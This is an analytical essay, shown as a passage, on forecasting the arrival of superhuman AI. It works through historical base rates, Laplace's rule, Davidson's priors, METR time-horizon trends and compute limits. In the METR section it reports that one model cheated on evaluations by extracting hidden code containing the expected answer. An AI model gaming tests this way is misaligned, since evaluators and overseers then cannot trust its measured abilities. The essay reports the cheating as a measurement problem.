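The structure of DNA is a clearer example. In 1944, biologists had good evidence that genes consist of DNA, but they did not know how a molecule could store information or copy itself. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 model suggested an answer to both questions. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned to read and edit genes without this model. Even then, scientists needed another 20 years to start moving genes between organisms.

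These cases support Benson-Tilsen's claim that a new concept can be indispensable, but they support long waits less strongly than people tend to assume. Watson and Crick had worked together for less than two years, and their first model was badly wrong. They succeeded quickly because others had already supplied X-ray photographs and chemical measurements. It took much longer to reach the stage where somebody could ask a precise question about the molecule. Benson-Tilsen believes that AI research hasn't reached that stage with intelligence. If he is right, this comparison should count from well before 1944, perhaps from 1869, when Friedrich Miescher first isolated DNA, which makes the wait 84 years.

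### Experts who were wrong about the date

People close to a breakthrough have sometimes dismissed it. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone hoping to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of a nuclear chain reaction while walking through London. Wattenberg (1993) writes in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* that Szilard took the remark as a personal challenge. Enrico Fermi's team had a chain reaction running on 2 December 1942.

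Rutherford's mistake was smaller than the legend suggests. He was discussing attempts to split atoms with beams of protons, which use far more energy than they release, and he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. Two days after the speech, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) dropped that qualification and reported in New Zealand that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* adds that Rutherford understood better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and feared its release before people had learned to live in peace. A forecast about present methods doesn't rule out success with new ones. The same limit applies to the claim that language models can't become superhuman AI, since somebody may be about to think of another approach.

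Szilard's own story somewhat supports the rarity claim. Spencer Weart, a historian of physics, writes that for over five years Szilard alone concentrated on nuclear energy and the secrecy it would require. Szilard didn't know which element would work. In December 1938 he gave up on the idea and told the British Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping his secret patent on the chain reaction. He did this within days of the discovery in Berlin that made the chain reaction practical.

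In 1901, after disappointing trials with a glider, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903. In between, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes in a couple of months, which is the sort of quick feedback Demski has in mind. Wilbur later said that this mistaken prediction had made him distrust himself and avoid all predictions.

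Stories like these make sceptical experts look less reliable than they are, because people retell a confident "never" when the thing happens soon afterwards but seldom retell a correct one. Suppose experts say of 1,000 inventions that they are decades away, and are wrong about 20. If people remember all 20 mistakes but only one in a hundred of the correct forecasts, we will hear about 20 mistakes and about 10 successes. The experts will seem to be wrong two-thirds of the time, when their real error rate was 2%.

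The same filter hides breakthroughs that people predicted and didn't get. Bhabha's forecast about fusion is much less famous than Rutherford's about fission. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His record is at least as relevant to AI timelines as Wilbur Wright's. Citing only the forecasts that were too pessimistic, or only those that were too optimistic, can make either side look foolish.

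### Choosing a fair class

A forecaster can guard against some of this by choosing the comparison class and the start date before looking at how long each breakthrough took. Someone who chooses the Manhattan Project because it was quick, or fusion because it was slow, has assumed the answer. The start date matters a great deal. The bomb took under seven years from the discovery of fission and almost twelve from Szilard's idea. AI research has been going for 70 years if it began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, but for only 14 if it began with the ImageNet victory.

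The breakthroughs in a reference class should also share the causes that made progress fast or slow. According to Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines*, forecasters have used "ambitious technologies" and "notable mathematical conjectures" as reference classes for AI. Once AI had become good at mathematics, the rate at which people had been solving famous conjectures was nearly useless as a guide to 2026. Forecasts of superhuman AI from past breakthroughs face the same risk, because people made all of those breakthroughs without AI that could do research. These forecasts could need a large adjustment if AI speeds up the search for new concepts, and a small one if it speeds up only the work that follows them.

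Failures belong in the class too, including little-known ones. "Known theory followed by a large project" looks reliably successful if the class includes only the bomb and Apollo. From 1946 to 1961 the American government spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Reactor physics was well understood by then, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was a national effort to reach advanced AI within about ten years. Its computers specialised in logic programming, which Hooker notes was poorly suited to neural networks. The project had money, talent and a deadline, but it relied on the wrong ideas. It is closer to what Benson-Tilsen fears about today's AI companies than anything in the history of physics, although its machines never came close to doing what present AI does.

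By these standards, Hanson's 2005 suggestion of a list of "unprecedented" events, compiled from what forecasters wrote at the time, is better than most of the comparisons people make. It would fix the starting dates in advance and include all the failures. But it would do badly on causes, because it would treat the Second Coming and the atomic bomb as the same kind of event.

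## What probabilities do base rates give?

Nobody has built superhuman AI in 70 years of trying, so its base rate so far is zero. The base rate of powered airplane flight was also zero in 1902, a year before the Wright brothers flew, so forecasters need a way to get a sensible probability from a record that contains only failures. The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to calculate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

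### Seventy years without success

Suppose superhuman AI has the same chance *p* of arriving each year, but nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace's starting point was to treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any one value, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^n. The average over all the values is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance of *k* more failures after *n* have already happened, so

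P(success within the next k years) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) = k/(n + k + 1).

If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, *n* is 70. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/72, or about 1.4%, for the next year and 5/76, or 6.6%, for the next five. The chance reaches 50% after another 71 years, because under this rule the median remaining wait is always one year longer than the wait so far.

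The start date matters a great deal:

| Start of the count | Years without success | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837, Babbage's design | 189 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1936, Turing's universal machine | 90 | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 2012, ImageNet victory | 14 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 50% |

A forecaster would have to start counting in 2024, around when the first reasoning models came out, to get the 60% that Benson-Tilsen objected to. But the high numbers at the bottom of the table come almost entirely from Laplace's starting assumption. Before any evidence comes in, his rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. A forecaster using it at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop would therefore have put the chance of AGI before 1967 at 91%.

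Laplace's rule also gives very different answers depending on what counts as a trial. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, the chance of success over some period is roughly 1 minus the ratio of the old total of researcher-years to the new total. The number of AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades. If total research effort keeps growing at that rate, it will be 1.7 times as large in five years, and the rule gives a 42% chance of success, compared with 6.6% when counting years. If each computer operation is a trial and the computation used in training runs grows fourfold a year, the total will be about 1,000 times as large in five years, and the rule gives a 99.9% chance.

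Those answers are too high because they rest on the assumption that the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. Nobody knows even roughly how much research or computing power superhuman AI needs, so it makes more sense to count each equal percentage increase as one trial. If research effort has always grown at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, and the five-year chance goes back to 6.6%. For computing power, the chance is about 13%, assuming that the largest training run today uses 10^26 operations, about 20 powers of ten more than a dollar bought in 1956, and that fourfold yearly growth adds three more by the end of 2031.

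### Davidson's first-trial probability

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to keep Laplace's method without its absurd starting point. He asked what someone should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much work and computing power had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

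Davidson's main change was to the chance of success in the first year, which he called the first-trial probability. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. If it is 1/*N* instead, the formula becomes

P(success within the next k years) = k/(N + n + k − 1).

To choose *N*, Davidson used four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggested to him |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
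| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He thought the first class was the most informative. He listed 11 successes from the history of science and technology, which had taken a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, his cautious estimate assumed a 25% chance of success in a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. The second class worked as a check, because if many fields each had a high chance of producing something transformative, such technologies would arrive far more often than they do.

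Davidson called all these arguments weak and settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With each year as a trial, that gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researcher-years raised it to 8%, because AI research had been growing much faster than American research as a whole, which had grown by 4.3% a year. Counting computing power raised it to 15%. He gave these three versions equal starting weights, put another 10% on AGI being impossible, and shifted weight away from any version under which AGI had been likely before 2021. The result was 8% by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.

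The 8% deliberately leaves out everything people have learned from studying AI, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast today. The formula still shows where a low probability comes from. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370, and the chance for the next five years is 1.3%. Nearly all of the pessimism therefore comes from the initial 1/300 rather than the failures. AI researchers' repeated unfulfilled promises since the 1950s are not enough to conclude that it must be a long way off.

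Davidson's reviewers included Alan Hájek and Robin Hanson, and he notes that reviewers suggested other reference classes. Hájek holds that probabilities are relative to a choice of condition, and that matters here because changing the class can change the answer severalfold. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from Epoch AI, called the method useless, doubting that there was any clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this by starting from the chance of success in the first 100 years, which doesn't depend on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But his figure for that chance, 25%, is still a judgement.

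Another commenter, on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought Davidson's dates were too late. The commenter argued that more and more people wonder when AI will arrive, so most of them will live shortly before it does. If their number grows exponentially until then, a typical one lives just one doubling before AI arrives. Curious people in 1965 could have reasoned the same way. The argument is Laplace's rule with each curious person as a trial, and it has the same fault as counting researcher-years one by one.

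Davidson's method ignores how close AI already is to AGI, which is its most important weakness and one he listed himself. In 2021 he thought this omission made the method's near-term probabilities too high, because AI was then nowhere near AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low.

### How long conjectures stayed open

Davidson's figure for mathematics came from AI Impacts, a research group that collects data relevant to AI forecasting. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* explains that the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, with the dates they were posed and solved, and updated the list in 2020. To account for unsolved conjectures, the group used a method from medical statistics that also counts patients who are still alive when a study ends. For each age, the method takes the conjectures still open at that age and calculates what share were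 solved soon afterwards. Averaging the waits for solved conjectures alone would have made the typical wait look too short, because the hardest conjectures were still open.

The result closely fitted a constant hazard with a half-life of 117 years. This means a conjecture has a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, or 2.9% in five years, however long it has been open. The data has obvious biases. Wikipedia's editors may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and a conjecture may be famous only because it was hard.

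These biases look small compared with the change in 2026, when dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, as djbinder notes. At 0.6% a year, about three conjectures on a list of 500 should be solved each year. OpenAI's October release alone solved 90 problems from a list of the top 500, according to Leech and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because AI models ranked the problems on that list and AI Impacts used a different list. Still, a 2026 forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by a factor of about 30, counting only that release.

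The best example is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes roughly *n*^ω steps, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven value of ω since 1969. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey of public records from August, found no acceleration here at all. Six improvements after 2010 had brought ω down by 0.0024, to about 2.371. Two months later OpenAI's October release took it to 2.25, as Mowshowitz reports. At the earlier pace, that would have taken roughly 700 years. (The new method isn't yet faster in practice.)

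Applying the new mathematical rate to AI research would be a mistake, though. METR also looked at contests in making software more efficient, which are closer to what AI companies do. In one, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. AI had made five recorded contributions by August, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress, and METR couldn't tell whether the pace had changed. An AI system had also cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not outstanding by historical standards. METR said that AI companies might be making such discoveries faster in private. Even so, AI's record up to August showed that it speeds up different fields unevenly.

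All of Davidson's reference classes date from before AI could do much research. Their base rates are therefore a reasonable guide to superhuman AI only if you think AI will give little help with whatever is still missing.

### Several ideas, one after another

Laplace's rule treats the arrival of superhuman AI as a single event. If several ideas must come first, one after another, the Erlang distribution that Benson-Tilsen suggested is a better model.

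Let *m* be the number of ideas people would find on average in the period. If an idea takes three years on average, *m* for five years is 5/3. The probability of finding at least *k* ideas in that time is

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

The terms in the bracket cover the cases where people find none, one, two and so on, up to one too few. For a five-year period the results are:

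| Average time per idea | One idea missing | Three missing | Five missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 1.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 years | 81% | 23% | 3% |
| 18 months | 96% | 65% | 24% |

Two people who agree on how quickly researchers find ideas can give probabilities as far apart as 81% and 3% if one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks five are. If they agree that three are missing but disagree about the speed, their probabilities can be as far apart as 65% and 1.4%. You can't tell from a forecast alone whether people disagree about the number of ideas or the speed, because three ideas at three years each and five ideas at 18 months each give almost the same answer. However, AI that speeds up research matters much more to someone who thinks five slow ideas are missing than to someone who thinks one is.

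For a forecast of 60% within five years to be right, researchers must find an idea every five and a half years or so on average if one is missing, every 19 months if three are missing, and just under every year if five are missing. Demski's two changes in training method came 22 months apart. At that pace, the probability of finding two more within five years would be 76%. Since his own estimate was 30%, most of his doubt must have been about whether two would be enough.

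Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, which is why Benson-Tilsen proposed a mixture of Erlang distributions. Suppose each idea takes three years on average and the number missing is equally likely to be one, three or five. The chance of finding them all within five years is the average of 81%, 23% and 3%, or 36%. That is well above the 23% for three ideas, even though three is the average number. Uncertainty about speed has a similar effect. Someone who is sure that three ideas are missing, but thinks averages of ten years and 18 months per idea are equally likely, should say 33%. People who are very unsure about both quantities therefore can't justify a probability of a few per cent by picking a middling value for each.

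The probability also depends on whether the ideas must be found one after another. Benson-Tilsen's essay describes "sequential bottlenecks between many insights", and the Erlang distribution assumes them. If different groups could look for the ideas at the same time, with an average wait of three years for each, the chance of having all three within five years would be 53% instead of 23%. For five ideas, it would be 35% instead of 3%. Some discoveries do depend on earlier ones, as gene editing depended on knowing the structure of DNA. But memory and data-efficient learning, for example, look like problems that separate teams could solve in either order.

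Davidson also tried a model with steps in sequence. The yearly chance of AGI started out far lower than in his simple model, but after about 50 years of effort the two agreed to within a factor of about two. This is because he didn't assume how many steps were still left, and after so long there might be just one. The low numbers in the right-hand column of the table come from assuming that all five ideas are still missing today, which past failure can't establish, however long it has lasted.

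### Do growing inputs raise the yearly chance?

All of these models become less reliable when the effort is changing quickly. In an interview quoted in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Carl Shulman says that the computing power used for AI has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. He thinks this makes the chance of AGI in any one year unusually high.

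Suppose AGI could need anything between 10^26 and 10^41 operations, with each power of ten equally likely. The upper figure is Cotra's estimate for repeating the whole of evolution, which Davidson also uses. At fourfold growth a year, training runs pass through three of those 15 powers of ten in five years, so the chance of reaching AGI in that time is 20%. If they passed through powers of ten a quarter as fast, the chance would be 5%. On this assumption, the yearly chance will also fall again when companies can no longer afford such rapid growth, which was Demski's reason for expecting a drop after 2030.

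Benson-Tilsen replied that original theorists of intelligence are also a necessary input, and he thinks their number has grown only somewhat. New researchers tend to think alike, and many scale up, apply or vary existing ideas. When one insight depends on another, hiring more people barely shortens the wait.

Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 depends on which researchers one counts. His researcher-year method gives 7.9% if the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, but 3.2% if one counts only a group that grows by 3% a year. The second figure is lower than the one he gets by counting years alone. Nobody has a good count of original theorists, so Benson-Tilsen's claim about them is hard to check.

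His reply was stronger when only people could supply theory. The new constructions in the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that computing power can now produce some kinds of original work, though they are not theories of intelligence. If it can also produce the kind he has in mind, theory will no longer be scarce, because its supply will grow about as fast as the other inputs. If it can't, Shulman's 20% must be multiplied by the chance that somebody finds the theory in time. If that chance is 23%, as for three ideas at three years each, the 20% falls to about 5%.

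### Counting breakthroughs in AI

The most direct way to estimate how fast people find important ideas about AI is to count the recent ones. The trouble is deciding what counts. A strict list since 2012 might contain only the deep networks that won the ImageNet contest and the transformer, the network design from 2017 that language models use. A looser list would add chatbots trained on human feedback and reasoning models. A generous one might also include six more:

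- attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input (2014)
- generative adversarial networks, in which one network tries to fool another (2014)
- residual networks, which made very deep networks trainable (2015)
- AlphaGo's combination of learning and search (2016)
- language models trained first on general text and then adapted to particular tasks (2018)
- practical diffusion models for making images (2020)

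If three more breakthroughs are needed, each list leads to a different forecast:

| List | Breakthroughs in 14 years | Average gap | Chance of three more in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 7 years | 4% |
| Looser | 4 | 3.5 years | 17% |
| Generous | 10 | 17 months | 69% |

People could argue for any of these lists, and the forecasts cover nearly the whole range of opinion. Even people who agree on a list have very little data, since four events in 14 years are statistically compatible with an average gap of anything from about 17 months to 13 years. Starting the count at a breakthrough also inflates the rate. Without the ImageNet victory, the strict list has one breakthrough in 14 years, and the chance of three more in five years drops below 1%.

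The 69% estimate is wrong because it counts past breakthroughs more generously than missing ones. Someone who counts residual networks as a breakthrough should also count every missing idea of that size, and there could be far more than three. If the generous list has five times as many past breakthroughs as the strict one, it might also have 15 missing ones instead of three. The chance of finding 15 in five years at the generous list's rate is practically zero. Forecasters should use the same standard for past and missing ideas, but most arguments that AI "just needs" one or two things count missing ideas more strictly.

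Mathematics has the same difficulty, even though a proof is much easier to identify than a breakthrough. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, 90 of them on the top-500 list. According to Leech and colleagues, at least three of the results were worthy of a Fields Medal. Anyone estimating a rate of discovery from that one release could start from 372, 90 or three. A much larger count appears in Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, which describes a website where volunteers' AI agents had reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch. Many of those problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some of the proofs correctly answered questions that had been misstated.

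Adam Khoja, an AI safety researcher, sorts advances in AI into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as reasoning models, and rarer "paradigm shifts" such as the transformer. If continual learning needs only a standard breakthrough, the looser list is a fair guide to its timing, and its rate implies a 76% chance of another advance within five years. If continual learning needs a paradigm shift, the strict list implies a 51% chance over the same period. Benson-Tilsen would say that none of the ten advances is the kind of idea he means. The count would then be zero, and the forecast would again depend on Laplace's rule and the choice of start date.

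## How far can recent trends and forecasters' records be trusted?

Base rates don't account for how capable AI already is. A forecaster can include this by measuring AI's abilities over several years and extending the trend to see when it reaches the level of superhuman AI. This works only if superhuman AI consists of more of the same abilities, and if whatever has been improving them continues to do so.

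### Rising water and teams of horses

Demski drew a simple trend line of this kind in the 2025 debate. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models were learning from human-written text. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as stated, and instead based his case on newer training methods that need less human writing.

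He still took the rising line seriously, and he explained why by comparing it to water rising exponentially behind a dam. One observer fears that the water will soon overflow, and another says the top of the dam is still very far up. Because the growth is exponential, even a huge disagreement about the dam's height makes only a modest difference to the predicted date. If the water is 4 feet deep and its depth doubles every year, it overflows a 16-foot dam in two years and a 4,000-foot dam in ten.

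That arithmetic helps Demski only if the water is the right thing to measure, which he admitted was also in dispute. Benson-Tilsen makes this point with horses, which could never pull a skyscraper no matter how many people harnessed. He thinks technology usually advances as vehicles did, with each idea yielding less and less while people keep adding new ones. So progress can follow a smooth curve even if continuing it requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

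But a long smooth curve is also some evidence that the new ideas tend to arrive in time. Demski observed that most exponential curves eventually flatten out, but that new ones have so far kept starting. Benson-Tilsen's best answer is that AI improves in many separate respects, and it can improve in the ones people measure without improving in one that matters. Demski accepted that his line failed in some important respects, but the two disagreed about how important they were.

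Benson-Tilsen's other objection was that the rise came from human writing, which companies could exploit only once. He allowed that progress had other sources, some of them still untapped. Since nobody knew when those would start to contribute, he thought the past rise couldn't justify a 60% chance within five years.

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known graph of AI progress plots METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

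| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week |

The values up to February 2026 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the latest figure comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

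In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or tenfold growth every year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

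The length of software tasks that AI can complete must double 5.6 times to grow from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year. AI would reach year-long tasks in mid-2028 at the most recent pace, or in early 2030 at the old pace of seven months per doubling. Anyone who believes that completing year-long software tasks is enough to start an intelligence explosion therefore has good reason to hold a short timeline.

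The measurements are noisy, however. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. At the current doubling time, a 20% cut is equivalent to about five weeks of progress, and the whole confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans about 13 months. This much noise makes it hard to compare two models, but it is too small to account for the difference between a short timeline and a long one.

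Cheating also affects the results. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

How reliable the AI must be makes a bigger difference to the date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 25 minutes. METR assumes that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor whenever the task doubles in length, which would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. If the curve keeps the same shape, the horizon must double about eight times to raise success at tasks of a given length from 50% to 99%, which would take nearly two and a half years at the latest pace.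 A company that wants to replace its staff may need 99%, though people who check the AI's work can manage with less.

Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes METR's rule of thumb that a model always succeeds at a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, so retrying doesn't always help. He also points out that METR's human testers were new to the code. An employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time.

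Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human sample was small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer must be able to score them, they involve nobody else, and mistakes seldom have consequences. Some of these faults would change the forecast dates less than he implies. If every human completion time were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the whole line without changing its slope and delay each milestone by about a year. An error that grows with task length would matter more because it would change the slope.

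Very long tasks raise another problem. Cotra doubts that many software projects are really year-long tasks, since people can usually split them into pieces that take a few weeks. If so, AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some copies managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

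### Tasks inside the AI companies

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) is the hardest test of these trends so far. Naam compared METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. On real work, AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters who convert a model's general benchmark scores into METR's time horizon would have expected tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

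Part of this gap was expected, because METR and the scenario's forecasters both knew that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Allowing for the full tenfold difference reduces the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Even a 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 18 months, if the length of real tasks that AI can complete is growing as fast as it is on METR's tasks, but Naam argues that it is growing more slowly.

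OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. OpenAI reported its agents' success rates on research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the midpoints of those two ranges, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
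| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons fall outside the range they cover. But the result suggests why people can disagree about the same company, since OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones. Agents may fail some tasks regardless of length, because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for this, and says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusion.

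The 50% horizon doubles every five months, only somewhat slower than METR's figure, so Naam's criticism only slightly weakens Demski's argument, in which people stay in charge and can discard failures. It weakens the argument of *AI 2027* more.

METR has also tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where experts had already made 77 or more improvements. People spent roughly $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best made the training about 1.5% faster. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for human labour, $3,300 buys 22 hours, fairly close to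 the time horizons of other models from the first half of 2026. METR's graph may therefore be less misleading about hard optimisation work than Naam's comparison suggests, though the cost estimates are very uncertain.

### What benchmarks leave out

METR's measure and the companies' figures both cover work that somebody can score. A company can train a model directly on such work and quickly tell whether a change to the model helped. The skills needed for this work therefore improve fastest, and the training probably helps with similar scored tasks more than with anything else. Other skills, such as noticing what matters in a confusing situation or realising that the boss has asked the wrong question, don't appear on the graphs because nobody knows how to score them. A forecaster who assumes that these skills improve as fast as benchmark scores will expect AI to replace researchers too soon.

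The error can be large because a whole job requires both kinds of skill. Suppose each must become 64 times better. A scored skill that doubles every four months would reach that level in two years, while an unscored one that doubles every year would take six. For the four years in between, AI would do very well on tests but still be unable to do the job.

Forecasters can correct for this by estimating when AI will reach the top score on a benchmark, then adding time for each difference between the benchmark and the real job, such as larger projects, slower feedback and lower cost. This is better than ignoring the differences, but the added times are mostly guesses, and forecasters can't add time for differences that nobody has noticed.

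The list of supposed obstacles can also be too long. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people in the industry thought the lack of continual learning, or of some other major improvement, was holding AI agents back. Two months later, programmers found the new agents very useful, though as far as he could tell nobody had made progress on any of those obstacles.

Tests of messier work show AI improving from a low level. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, the best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, while the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. When Wiblin recorded his review in July 2026, an AI had been running a real café in Stockholm for two months. It had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it had ordered 120 eggs that the café couldn't cook, and the bank balance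 had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which added work that needs judgement. AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test takes something close to the research taste that AI would need to improve itself without people, so the models' failure to design useful ones counts against the fastest forecasts.

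Nobody can say whether the gap between tidy and messy work is closing. Wiblin calls this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a reason it is so hard to answer. A small rise in an AI test score could reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none, whereas each extra degree on a thermometer means the same increase in heat. The tests can show that one model is better than another, but showing that AI improves twice as fast at coding as at judgement would require a common scale, which nobody has.

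Present trends can also make progress look slower than it will be. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, the abilities people cared about most nine years later. Anyone extending the trends of 2016 would have missed these abilities, because AI was so bad at them that there was no trend to extend. Skills that aren't measured today could improve just as suddenly. A forecaster should therefore widen the range of dates in both directions, but mainly towards later ones, because AI has to acquire every skill the job needs.

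### When computing power grows more slowly

Demski expected the yearly chance of superhuman AI to fall sharply after about 2030, mainly because spending on computing clusters can't keep growing at its recent rate. He used Vladimir Nesov's estimate that the computing power of the systems used for the largest training runs grows 160-fold every four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. Demski had an intuition that if progress continued at the pace of 2020 to 2030, superhuman AI would arrive within that decade, but he declined to endorse this as a prediction.

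The limit is real, though it could arrive gradually. Wiblin explains that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have grown faster than that partly by taking chips and memory that would otherwise have gone to phones, games and other computers. By 2030 they are on course to use a huge share of the total supply, which will leave little more for them to take.

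The slowdown may have already begun. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimated that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

How far the yearly chance would fall depends on what happens to algorithms. Suppose superhuman AI requires some unknown amount of computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. The yearly chance is then proportional to the yearly growth in powers of ten. Suppose too that computing power goes from growing 3.55-fold a year to 1.7-fold, which is what 20% more chip-making machines and 40% better chips would give. With the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms that Ho and colleagues estimated, the results are:

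| Algorithmic progress | Fall in the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Continues at sixfold a year | 24% |
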